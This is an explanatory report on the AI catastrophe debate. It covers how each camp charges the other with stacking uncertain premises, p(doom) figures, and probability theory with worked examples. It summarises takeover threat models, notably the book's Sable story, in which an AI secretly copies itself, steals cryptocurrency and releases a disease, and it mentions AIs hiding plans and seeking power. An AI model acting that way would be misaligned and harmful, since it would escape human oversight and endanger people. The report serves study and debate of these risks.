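# How people worried about AI catastrophe and people who are not accuse each other of stacking weak premises

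## The two charges and the terms they use

Some researchers and writers think advanced artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This report calls that view high concern. Low concern is the view that this chance is small, whatever other harms AI may do. Each camp accuses the other of resting its conclusion on a stack of doubtful premises that would all have to be true.

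Both accusations appear a few sentences apart in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about AI risk for years. The book is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and they argue for the claim in its title. Alexander summarises the case for danger by saying that nobody really understands how to give an AI specific goals, that AI is getting smarter quickly, and that it may at some point become smarter than people. He adds that humans displaced chimpanzees and other animals because they were more intelligent, so AI may eventually displace humans.

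He then grants that there is a "reasonable answer", one that "objects to chaining many assumptions". In his version, smarter-than-human AI may take a long time to arrive, a long time after that to spread through the economy, and longer still to overcome the advantages that people start with. Together, these delays may put the danger more than a century away, by which time people may know far better how to control such systems.

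In the next paragraph he turns the complaint on the sceptics. He writes that it is hard to choose the probabilities so that less than 5–10% remains on "the full nightmare scenario" within the coming decade. A sceptic who wants to go lower, he says, needs "enough epicycles to defuse the argument". Epicycles were extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' paths to make an Earth-centred model match what they saw, so the word implies that the reassuring view is contrived. Alexander gives no calculation for the 5–10%, and his review gives sceptics who think the delays are both likely and long no reason to accept that floor.

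The charge against high concern is that a catastrophe is unlikely because it needs many uncertain things to happen, while the charge against low concern is that nobody should count on safety because it needs many uncertain things to go well. Preventing any one of the events that disaster requires would be enough for survival, just as the failure of any one required safeguard would be enough for disaster. Richard Hanania's essay *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* makes the first charge by observing that sceptics need to be right about only one of their objections. A reader replied that AI might kill everyone in several different ways, and that only one of them has to work.

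### Conjunction, disjunction and the other basic terms

A conjunction is a claim that is true only if all its parts are true. For example, catching a connecting flight may require the first plane to land on time, the queue at passport control to be short and the second gate to be open. A disjunction is true if at least one of its parts is true. The kitchen floor will be wet if a pipe bursts, the washing machine leaks or someone leaves a tap running. A conjunction is at most as probable as its least probable part, and a disjunction is at least as probable as its most probable part.

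*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the distinction to AI. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats catastrophe from power-seeking AI as a conjunction of six conditions, while Soares treats catastrophe as a disjunction of several conditions, each sufficient on its own. The entry calls both kinds of model simplifications, since a real disaster might follow from two conditions holding together or from a third holding alone. A camp that calls its opponents' claim "conjunctive" therefore still has to show which conditions are necessary and which are alternatives.

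The premises also concern alignment and superintelligence. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A satnav set to find the shortest route can follow that setting and still lead the driver down a flooded farm track. The worry is that an AI system able to resist correction could fail to do what people intend in the same way. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, including science, strategy and persuasion, as a pocket calculator already does at arithmetic. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares are not afraid of any existing AI system. Their argument concerns systems that would reason and plan far better than any human who has ever lived.

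### The camps and their numbers

People in this debate often state a p(doom), their personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It resembles a forecaster's "30% chance of rain", but without a specified place or day.

Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe cover almost the whole scale. In September 2025, Alexander found MIRI "kind of cagey" about its number and guessed that it was around 95–99%. He called himself a "boring moderate" with a figure below 25%. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has publicly doubted such scenarios since 2018, cites other posts in which Alexander's estimate ranges from one in five to one in three. Another reviewer of the Yudkowsky and Soares book put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and some well-known sceptics go lower. The computer scientist Yann LeCun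 calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

No agreed probability of catastrophe separates the camps, and people who give low estimates can still be worried. The reviewer who estimated 2.6%, for example, called the situation dire and urged readers to take jobs in alignment research.

Members of each camp also disagree with one another. In the high-concern camp, MIRI wants governments to ban further progress in AI, while Alexander and most of the people he knows in AI safety favour gradual measures such as making companies more transparent. Alexander reports that MIRI compares this approach to wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. Asterisk's review *More Was Possible* finds wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but much less agreement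 that everyone would die as a result.

The low-concern side includes people who would agree on little else. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* as founders of Mechanize, an AI company. Their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. Lennard (2026) attacks the industry in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She objects that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while technology executives grow rich.

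Comparing these percentages does not show the size of the disagreement, partly because they refer to different events. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which reports both figures, describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. One person's figures can also vary a good deal with the wording. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover.

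Time limits differ as well, and many estimates have none. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns readers of this in its *List of p(doom) values*. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" for a period of one year. His figure is compatible with Hubinger's for ten years, though it sounds many times more alarming, because it covers a much wider event than extinction. In the full sentence, which Wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the event is that problems with misaligned AI stop you from going about life normally, whether because you are dead or enslaved or because a major war has started.

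Some claims about AI catastrophe are conditional. The title of the Yudkowsky and Soares book begins with "If". In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance of disaster at 50%, assuming someone creates superintelligence. A person who shared that view but thought superintelligence had only an even chance of arriving would report 25%, leaving aside other routes to disaster. Their estimates would look far apart although they agreed entirely about the danger of superintelligence.

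Even when the event, the date and the conditions are specified, it is unclear how far a probability estimate can be relied on. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". In 2024 he had said that his own impression was more than 50%, but that he arrived at 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account.

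### The word "doomer"

People who are highly concerned are usually called "doomers", and many of them dislike the word. They complain that outsiders chose it, often to mock them, and that it turns an estimate that evidence might change into membership of a tribe. The word is also vague, since some people use it only for those whose p(doom) exceeds 80% and others use it for anyone who takes the risk seriously. Qureshi's summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview calls it Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, meaning a passive pessimist who distrusts technology.

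People who still use "doomer" answer that the camp has never settled on another name. "AI safety" now covers a lot of work unrelated to extinction, and "AI pessimist" would include critics who are as scathing about predictions of doom as they are about AI companies. The word is not always hostile, either. Alexander writes of a "moderate-doomer story" that he finds more believable than MIRI's, and *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a journalist's introduction to interviews with Hinton and others, uses the word without contempt. People with low concern have a similar complaint about the phrase "AI risk deniers".

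### Too many premises, weak premises, unstated premises

The accusation of stacking premises often combines three complaints that need different answers. Barnett and colleagues make all three against Yudkowsky and Soares in a single essay. They object to "long chains of abstract reasoning", call the theoretical arguments weak, and say that the book does not clearly lay out its premises.

The complaint about number is that even plausible premises become improbable together, but it applies only to premises that the conclusion needs. The middle of the book tells a story in which an AI called Sable hides instructions in a consumer product, steals cryptocurrency, runs a secret copy of itself and releases a disease. Alexander remarks that each twist gives readers another chance to think it "sounds kind of crazy". The story is very improbable as a prediction of exactly these events, but the book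 presents it as one example among many possible ones, and its thesis could be true even if none of those events happened. The right answer to this complaint is to show that some of the steps are optional, or that the others become likely once one has happened.

An argument with a single premise can still be a bad one. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the book's central claim, that AI systems will be seriously misaligned however people train them, "barely justified". Barnett and colleagues also find the claim weak. The book relies on an analogy with evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but produced people who use contraception. They argue that evolution can act on a brain only through the genome, whereas AI training adjusts every parameter of the network directly, and so should produce something much closer to what the trainers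 want. Whether they are right depends on evidence about training, not on the number of premises. The same complaint can be made against people who are not worried about AI catastrophe. Alexander mocks critics who rely on the single weak premise that one failed prediction proves all predictions fail.

Unstated premises are harder to argue about because somebody has to find them first. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a post that defends the book against a critic, says that both the book and its defender rely on "a lot of hidden assumptions". Kraus finds several in the Sable story: the company does no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Alexander objects to a new technique that suddenly makes Sable much smarter, which he calls "an extra unjustified assumption". He says that if the authors believe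 in it, it is their crux with everyone else (a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute) and deserves a proper defence. Alexander's own p(doom) is up to 25%, so sceptics are not the only people who object to extra assumptions.

Reassuring arguments also have gaps of this sort. Alexander points to people who say that the real danger is some present harm, not superintelligence, which works only if there cannot be two dangers. Barnett and colleagues expect engineers to make AI safe as they made cars and planes safe, by fixing problems in successive versions. They defend the premise that AI will pass through intermediate stages at which people can still correct it. They say much less about a further premise, that fixes that work on those weaker systems will also work on systems strong enough to defeat everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this second premise and,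 by Kraus's account, compare it to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

An author who answers the complaint about hidden premises by listing them all invites the complaint that there are too many. A short argument, in turn, may be short because it leaves much out. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) responds to Pinker's doubts about the concept of intelligence by saying that each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last and that AI will at some point pass human level. He writes that his argument needs "nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this". That may be all it needs on intelligence, but to get from there to a catastrophe it also needs the claims about goals and displacement from his review the year before.

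## What probability theory says about chains of premises and lists of alternatives

The chance that several claims are all true depends on how probable each one is once the earlier ones are true. Mathematicians call the exact relation the chain rule. For three claims it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

P means probability, and P(B given A) is the probability of B assuming that A is true. The rule holds for any claims. Many people use a simpler version, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), which is reliable only if the claims are independent, meaning that learning that some of them are true doesn't change the probability of the others.

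Suppose each of three siblings has a 50% chance of catching a cold that is going round their school. If their infections are independent, the chance that all three fall ill is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Now suppose that half of all colds are very contagious and give each child a 90% chance of falling ill, while the other half give each child only a 10% chance. Nobody knows which kind this one is, so each child's chance is still 50%. But the chance that all three fall ill is now 36.5%, the average of 72.9% for the more contagious kind and 0.1% for the less contagious kind.

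The chain rule gives the same answer. The first child has a 50% chance of falling ill. If she does, the cold is more likely to be a catching one, which raises the second child's chance to 82%. If both fall ill, the third child's chance rises to 89%. Multiplying these figures gives 36.5%, nearly three times the answer for independent infections, even though each child's overall chance of falling ill is still 50%.

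A shared cause is enough for this to happen, even if the siblings do not infect one another. Premises about AI can share causes too. If AI systems turn out to be very hard to understand, people will find it harder both to align them and to notice when alignment has failed. Someone who estimates the probability of each failure separately and multiplies the two will underestimate the probability of both.

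Correlation can also lower the chance that all the claims are true, when the truth of one makes another less likely. If three claims each have a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true can be anywhere from zero to 50%. The range is much narrower when each claim is nearly certain. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all three are true is at least 70%, however they are correlated.

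### Other routes to the same conclusion

Even a correct multiplication may not give the probability of the conclusion, since the conclusion could be true although some step in the argument is false. If G is the conclusion and R is the whole route that an argument takes to it, the law of total probability is

P(G) = P(G given R) × P(R) + P(G given not R) × P(not R).

The product along the route is the first of the two terms, so it is a lower bound on P(G). The philosopher of religion Alvin Plantinga (2000) illustrates this with a party in the section *Why Necessary?* of *Warranted Christian Belief*. Paul has a 90% chance of being there, and Eleonore has a 90% chance of being there if Paul is. Her chance of being there is therefore at least 81%. It would be 85% if she had a 40% chance of being there when Paul is not.

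Plantinga then adds two guests. Vonnie has an 80% chance of coming if Eleonore does, and Jim has a 95% chance of coming if Vonnie does, which brings the lower bound for Jim to about 62%. But Jim may go to 95% of parties no matter who else comes. In that case his chance of attending is 95%, and the calculation about his friends was correct but unnecessary.

The second term is zero only when the conclusion requires the route. An AI catastrophe cannot happen unless somebody builds an AI system capable of causing it, so the catastrophe can be no more probable than that premise. The theft of cryptocurrency in the Sable story sets no such limit, because an AI might get money another way or not need any. Forgetting the alternatives is one way to commit the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes a claim look less likely than it is by splitting it into many steps.

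### "At least one" and De Morgan's laws

For a list of alternatives, the easiest method is to work out the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1. If the alternatives are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If there are three independent routes to an outcome, each with a 20% chance, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. Adding the three chances to get 60% would be right only if no two routes could occur together.

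Correlation has the opposite effect here. The probability that at least one of the three siblings falls ill is 87.5% if their infections are independent, but only 63.5% if the type of cold affects them all. A shared cause thus makes it more likely that all the steps in a long chain happen, and less likely that at least one of a long list of alternatives does. Anyone who appeals to correlation to defend a chain of premises has to allow for it in a list of alternatives too.

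The subtraction works because of two rules called De Morgan's laws. "Not (A or B)" means the same as "not A and not B", and "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A or not B". Each camp can therefore turn the other's charge around, because if any one of several events would be enough to cause an outcome, avoiding that outcome requires that none of them happen.

If a catastrophe needs three independent conditions, each with an 80% chance, its probability is 0.8³, or 51.2%. A writer can also describe the same situation as three independent ways to escape, each with a 20% chance, which gives a 48.8% chance of survival. Catastrophe is slightly more likely than not under both descriptions, but the first sounds like an argument for low concern because so much has to happen, and the second sounds even more hopeful because it offers three chances of rescue.

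So neither camp gains anything from the logical form of its case. Ten independent conditions that are each 99% likely have a 90% chance of all holding, while there is less than a 10% chance that any of ten independent alternatives occurs if each is 1% likely. The writer also has some choice over how many parts to divide a case into. Surviving the coming year can be treated as one event, twelve monthly events or 365 daily ones, and its probability is the same each way.

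The same arithmetic covers the mixed case from *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, in which either A and B together or C alone would bring disaster. If A has a 50% chance and B has a 40% chance given A, they have a 20% chance of occurring together. If C has an independent 10% chance, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Neither "conjunctive" nor "disjunctive" fully describes such a disaster, and which part matters more depends on the probabilities.

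### One AI project and many

One proposal for combining the two forms in the AI debate treats risk as conjunctive for a single project and disjunctive over all the projects that people will ever undertake. For one project to cause a catastrophe, its AI system must have goals that give it a reason to seize power, its makers must have failed to align it, it must gain access to resources such as computers or people it can influence, and it must be capable enough to succeed. With illustrative probabilities of 40%, 25%, 70% and 70%, each conditional on the steps before it, the risk from one project is about 5%.

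People would then have to avoid catastrophe in every project. If each of n projects independently has a probability p of causing one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for several values.

| Chance per project | 1 project | 10 projects | 50 projects | 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
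| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

On these assumptions, two people could agree that the next powerful AI system will probably be harmless and still disagree about whether humanity will survive the century, if one expects a handful of such systems and the other expects hundreds.

The large figures in the table depend on the projects' risks being independent, but AI projects may have a lot in common. Suppose they all use the same alignment method, which has a 10% chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, each project has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and otherwise none does. The risk from any single project is still 5%, but the risk that at least one of ten projects ends in catastrophe is just under 10%, compared with 40% if they were independent. Even with a thousand projects, the risk would be no more than 10%, because a catastrophe can happen only if the method is flawed.

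Shared fate also changes what people can learn from success. After one safe project, the chance that the common method is flawed falls from 10% to 5.3%, and after five it is about 0.3%. If the projects are independent and everyone already knows that each has a 5% risk, the sixth still has a 5% risk after five safe ones. Safe projects are evidence against a shared flaw only if the early systems were strong enough for the flaw to show. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that weaker systems can test for it, so a run of safe projects would reassure them much less than it would reassure Barnett and colleagues.

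The risk per project need not stay constant either. If it starts at 5% and halves with each new project, the total never reaches 10%, however many projects follow. If it falls from 5% to 1% and then stays there, independent projects will almost certainly produce a catastrophe eventually if people keep starting new ones. The risk per project could also rise as more capable systems reach less careful developers. The formula's result is only as reliable as the assumptions about these changes, and mathematics alone does not guarantee a high total for many projects or a low total for one.

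### Chains, cables and dwindling probabilities

Long before the dispute about AI, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce advised against reasoning that forms "a chain which is no stronger than its weakest link" in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868). He preferred a cable, whose fibres may be very slender if they are numerous and closely connected. Haack (2020) explains in *From the Chain to the Cable* that Peirce was criticising Descartes, who modelled philosophy on mathematical proof and relied on a single thread of inference. Peirce wanted philosophers to imitate the successful sciences, which start from premises that people can examine and rely on many different arguments.

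A chain of uncertain premises is usually weaker than its weakest link, which is worse than Peirce's image suggests. Six independent links at 90% each have only a 53% chance of all holding. In a cable, by contrast, each added strand raises the probability of the conclusion. Suppose that a claim starts at even odds, and that each of five observations is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each observation doubles the odds, so one raises the probability to 67%, and all five raise it to 97%, or odds of 32 to 1.

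This works only if the fibres are separate. Five newspaper reports copied from one news agency provide little more evidence than one report. A cable also differs from a disjunction, or list of alternative routes, although neither fails when one item does. Five arguments that alignment is difficult would form a cable because they support the same premise, whereas five ways an AI might kill everyone would form a disjunction because they are different events. Someone can have many good arguments for one premise when the conclusion needs several, or a single argument for a danger that could arise by many routes.

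Plantinga's party guests were preparation for a larger argument about chains. He wanted to show that historical evidence alone cannot support firm belief in Christianity, so that believers need another source of knowledge, which he takes to be the Holy Spirit. He set out a historical case in six steps and gave each one what he considered a generous probability, conditional on background knowledge and the steps before it:

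| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| God exists | at least 90% |
| God would make some revelation to humankind | 90–100% |
| Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central Christian doctrines | 70–90% |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 60–80% |
| In raising Jesus, God endorsed his teachings | 90% |
| The extension of those teachings to the doctrines is true | 70–90% |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives 21%, and multiplying the midpoints of the ranges gives about 35%. Plantinga calls this difficulty "the principle of dwindling probabilities". He complains that people who argue this way tend to treat each probable step as a known fact instead of multiplying the probabilities.

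He is right to warn against that habit, and he uses a die to show where it leads. A die will probably not land on one, probably not on two, and so on up to six. Anyone who accepted all six statements as established would have to conclude that the die will land on no number. The example also shows why ignoring correlation is a mistake. Each statement has a probability of 83%, and multiplying the six as if they were independent gives 33%, but the chance that all of them are true is zero because the die must land on one of the six numbers.

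The figures of 21% and 35% are weaker evidence than they look because, as Plantinga points out, both are lower bounds. A minimum of 35% is compatible with a true probability of 90%. In *Rationality and public evidence*, a later reply to a critic, Plantinga (2001) concluded that such arguments do not show Christian belief to be more probable than not on the evidence that everyone shares. This conclusion is about how much one kind of argument can prove, so using it to estimate how probable Christianity is would also require the claim that no other route or evidence adds much.

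### The replies to Plantinga

The critic was Richard Swinburne, the philosopher whose historical case Plantinga had used as his model. *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* (Swinburne 2004) begins with the other routes, which Plantinga had mentioned but left out of the total. For example, God might have endorsed the teaching of the church Jesus founded without raising Jesus to endorse his own teachings. Swinburne does not think this very likely, but an accurate figure has to include such possibilities.

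Swinburne then objects that if dwindling were a serious difficulty in itself, it would affect every long argument in history or science. Suppose someone draws 90 widgets at random from a batch of 100 and finds that all 90 are red. A 90% chance that the whole batch is red seems reasonable. By the chain rule, that 90% is the product of ten probabilities, the first that the 91st widget is red, the second that the 92nd is red given that the 91st is, and so on. These must average more than 98%. Swinburne finds this unsurprising, because the widgets already examined support every step. Intermediate probabilities can be very high when the claims fit well with the evidence and with one another, and a default of 80% or 90% per step would then be much too low.

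Swinburne's other objection is that a historian usually introduces new evidence along with each new claim. He accepts that, on a fixed body of evidence, adding a claim to a conjunction can never make the conjunction more probable. But two claims together can be more probable on all the evidence than the first claim was on part of it. Swinburne says that his original book argued this way, though he concedes that it did not make the probabilistic structure clear.

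Timothy and Lydia McGrew, who both write on probability and religion, argued the point about evidence more forcefully. Timothy McGrew's *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004) began an exchange that continued in 2006 with a reply from Plantinga and a joint rejoinder from the McGrews. In their view, Plantinga had confused a prior probability, which someone holds before considering a piece of evidence, with a posterior probability, which takes that evidence into account. An agnostic may give the existence of God a 50% chance before considering the testimony for the resurrection. Lydia McGrew (2010) argues in *Pure philosophy of religion* that this 50% is not an upper limit on the probability of the resurrection afterwards, because strong testimony would also raise the probability of God's existence.

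Suppose, for example, that a general claim has a prior probability of 50%, and a specific claim that entails it has a prior of 0.5%. Someone then finds evidence that is 10,000 times more likely if the specific claim is true than if it is false. The specific claim rises to about 98% and the general one to about 99%. The general claim is still more probable, as it must be, but its prior of 50% no longer matters. The McGrews' critics can accept this arithmetic and still reject the McGrews' assessment of how strong the real testimony is.

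*Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (McGrew, 2018) discusses the philosopher Thomas Crisp's attempt to rescue a version of the argument. Crisp accepted that, in general, new evidence can raise a prior. But he doubted that anyone could say how much more likely the evidence for the resurrection would be if some god existed than if none did. Unless it would be much more likely, the probability of the resurrection could not rise far. Even evidence that was twice as likely would raise a 50% prior only to 67%.

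Lydia McGrew answers with the example of an email from a stranger in Croatia. She imagines that she has never heard of the country and has no idea how likely any Croatian would be to write to her about philosophy. She would still reasonably conclude from the email that its sender exists, and therefore that at least one Croatian does. People can often see that evidence strongly favours a specific claim without first estimating how well a vaguer claim predicts that evidence. Her example does not show that the evidence for the resurrection is equally clear. She relies on detailed historical arguments made elsewhere for that.

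Accounts differ on whether Plantinga conceded. The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, in an answer on Biola University's website, says Plantinga agreed with McGrew's analysis and objected only to how Swinburne had first presented the case. Lydia McGrew, writing after their last exchange, says Plantinga was still treating the prior as if it were the posterior.

On the same evidence, each additional premise that the conclusion needs, and that remains uncertain given the others, still lowers the conclusion's probability. But the replies show that nobody can work out how much by counting premises. A critic of a long argument has to identify a premise that the conclusion needs and explain why it is doubtful even if the earlier ones are true and all the current evidence is taken together. For example, a low estimate made years ago of the chance of powerful AI does not limit the risk of catastrophe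 today if the systems built since then have made powerful AI more likely. Later evidence could just as easily raise an old, pessimistic estimate of the chance that alignment would succeed.

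## The charge against high concern: catastrophe needs every step to happen

Richard Hanania, an American political commentator, for years found the arguments for AI catastrophe somewhat compelling but still felt they were wrong. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, he explains that feeling by arguing that people who predict catastrophe have to win every argument, so many weak objections can together make a strong case against them. If there are ten objections and each has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

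He then lists eight views that do not sound crazy to him, with probabilities that he "just made up":

| Objection | Probability |
|---|---|
| Returns to intelligence diminish so steeply that a superintelligence has no great advantage over people | 25% |
| Alignment is fairly trivial, perhaps a matter of telling the system to use common sense | 30% |
| AI seeks power only if someone programs it to | 25% |
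| AI is benevolent, perhaps because reason and morality go together | 10% |
| A superintelligence finds it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around | 10% |
| Several superintelligent systems check and balance one another | 10% |
| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% |
| "Intelligence" is a mistaken idea, and there are only separate abilities for separate domains | 35% |

The chance that all eight are wrong is 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 12%. Hanania treats this as the chance that AI ends humanity, and expects that arguments he has not thought of would lower it.

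Hanania also gives a 40% chance that nobody could prevent the disaster even in theory, and another 40% chance that politics would block any solution. Multiplying 12% by 0.6 twice gives about 4%. That is the chance of a catastrophe that people could have prevented, so it may help someone decide whether to work on the problem, but his p(doom) is still 12%. He considers 4% high enough that some people should work on it. He disagrees with people who think catastrophe is more likely than not, or that it follows obviously from a few maxims about intelligence and power.

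### Testing the 12%

Multiplying the eight figures is correct only if the objections are independent, and Hanania himself doubts that they are. He asks whether the claim that AI seeks power only when programmed to is just one way for alignment to be trivial. He also thinks the objection about diminishing returns is close to the one about the concept of intelligence. Dropping the 25% objection from each pair raises the chance of catastrophe from 12% to about 22%, and that of a preventable catastrophe from 4% to about 8%.

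Hanania answers that there are more ways to divide arguments than to combine them. He writes that if he listed every way people might solve alignment and gave each a probability, the case for doom "would look worse". The list might have that effect, but it should not change the probability of doom. If the 30% chance that alignment is trivial covers three independent and equally likely possibilities, each has a chance of about 11%, and the chance that at least one is true is still 30%. Someone who gave each 15% would arrive at 39%, and would have become more optimistic about alignment without learning anything about it.

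Objections that differ in meaning can still be correlated. If AI research does not stagnate and intelligence turns out to be a single powerful ability, the world is rather like the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and some of the remaining objections may be less likely to hold in it. If each objection after the first were half as likely as Hanania supposes, given that the earlier ones had failed, the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. Without any assumption about how the objections are related, his eight percentages are compatible with any chance from zero to 65%. The chance is 65% if the two 35% objections are true in exactly the same cases and the less likely objections are true only in those cases.

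Some of the objections may also fail to rule out catastrophe even if true. Hanania says that superintelligent systems balancing one another would create dangers for humanity as well as opportunities. If a superintelligence kept people around because they were useful to it, they might survive but still permanently lose control of their future.

One reader turned the argument around, pointing out that only one way of killing everyone has to work, and called the whole method a flawed use of probability. Ten independent ways, each with a 20% chance of working, would "prove" an 89% chance of doom, just as Hanania's ten objections "prove" an 89% chance of safety.

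Hanania's calculation and the reader's cannot both be right, but the reader's does not simply cancel Hanania's. An objection such as indefinite stagnation would rule out every route to disaster, so the routes matter only if all such objections fail. If there is a 12% chance that they all fail, and an 89% chance that at least one route then leads to disaster, the overall risk is about 11%. Adding more routes cannot raise it above 12%. That limit holds only if each objection would rule out every route and the 12% is sound. The reader is right that a long list with invented percentages can make either conclusion look probable.

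Hanania also appeals to the burden of proof. He compares predictions of doom to the belief that aliens have visited Earth, which requires that superintelligent aliens exist, that they want to come, that physics allows the journey, that the journey is worth making, and that they are clumsy enough to keep getting caught but only in grainy photographs. He concludes that the side with the elaborate story must show that it is plausible. This is a fair demand of the Sable story if anyone offers it as a forecast. It is less clear that a general claim of danger is the more elaborate one. As another reader put it, "The future will be science-fictional either way", and a future in which people live safely alongside superintelligence would be just as strange.

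### Long reasoning with imperfect concepts

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, makes a more careful version of the charge. He puts the chance of doom at around 10% and is uneasy about people who put it at 80% by 2070. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he observes that models like Carlsmith's, which split the risk into a few conditions, tend to give lower estimates. Soares takes this as a sign that the method is biased. Sempere replies that it may also be a sign that catastrophe really does require several things to happen. To him, AI causing a great catastrophe and that catastrophe killing everyone seem like two distinct steps.

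He would give some probability to each explanation, though he leans towards thinking that AI risk is more conjunctive than disjunctive. He resists the pressure in his social circle to treat the question as settled, as if everyone knew that "conjunctive chains of reasoning have been debunked" because Soares had written a blog post about it.

Sempere worries mainly that each step of the reasoning can seem correct even when its concepts fit the world imperfectly. His example is Georgism, the proposal that governments should raise all their revenue from a tax on the value of land. The argument is that nobody can make more land, and the value of a site does not depend on what its owner does, so the tax should not distort anyone's decisions. This reasoning appears sound and has persuaded many people, but somebody would have to measure the value of the land, and that could introduce inefficiency.

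Sempere suspects that something similar has happened with AI. Many of the arguments he absorbed came from people imagining AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reasoner, or a much stronger version of Eurisko, an early AI program. Such pictures suggested an AI with alien values and a boundless desire for power, which would hide its plans until it could win. Sempere thinks some of these concerns apply to systems built by deep learning, the method behind today's AI, but he is not sure which ones. He also accepts that an arbitrarily capable AI would be very dangerous, but he doubts that people can learn much from this about the next few decades, because he expects the dangers to appear earlier in limited forms.

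To allow for doubts about an argument's concepts, Sempere recommends asking what probability the model gives, whether its concepts can support the reasoning, and what the risk would be if they cannot. If an argument implies an 80% risk, there is an even chance that its concepts are good enough, and the risk would otherwise be 5%, the overall estimate is 42.5%. This is the law of total probability again, and it can also raise an estimate. The same doubts about an argument that implied a 1% risk would raise the figure to 3%. Distrust of concepts therefore weakens confident estimates at both ends of the scale, and it weakens 95% more than Sempere's 10%. He has other reasons for his lower figure, including a suspicion that worried people have spent far more effort on finding arguments than sceptics have. He also gave only a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable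 by 2070, an estimate that predates today's AI agents.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in the comments and agreed with more of this than the word "debunked" implies. He thinks Soares's arguments for a disjunctive view are good, but that a reasonable person could reject them. He also thinks people should work out how conjunctive AI risk is by looking at the problem rather than assuming an answer. But he maintains that reasoning in many stages is unreliable as a general method, unless there is a strong prior reason to think the outcome needs every stage.

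Bensinger disagrees with Sempere about the effect of deep learning. He thinks it has made catastrophe more likely, because it is an opaque way to build a mind and gives engineers little control over what goes on inside. The mildness of early systems did not reassure him much. He wrote that it might mean people had more time, but they would still have to use that time to solve alignment before somebody built the dangerous systems. Sempere expects early, limited dangers to help people adapt, and Bensinger asks how that would protect them from a superintelligence. They disagree about what people can learn from weak systems, and counting the steps in either man's argument would not settle that.

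A later exchange in the same comments shows how the list of premises can grow. Another commenter objected that two of Bensinger's premises were about software in general, and would equally show that PowerPoint kills everyone. Bensinger replied that he had been assuming that general intelligence is very powerful, that people can automate it, and that it is not friendly by default. He added that critics could keep drawing out premises for as long as they liked, since any argument has further background assumptions. For instance, he had not said that intelligence is a property of matter rather than of souls that God gives to certain species. His complaint is reasonable for that premise, which hardly anyone in the debate doubts. But many sceptics reject "not friendly by default", and his argument needed that premise from the start.

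### What the 2025 book takes for granted

Barnett and colleagues treat *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to a standard case for doom, but say its unstated premises make it hard to reply to. The book's chapter on why AI will be misaligned has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company and its AI, but they say it contains effectively no empirical research.

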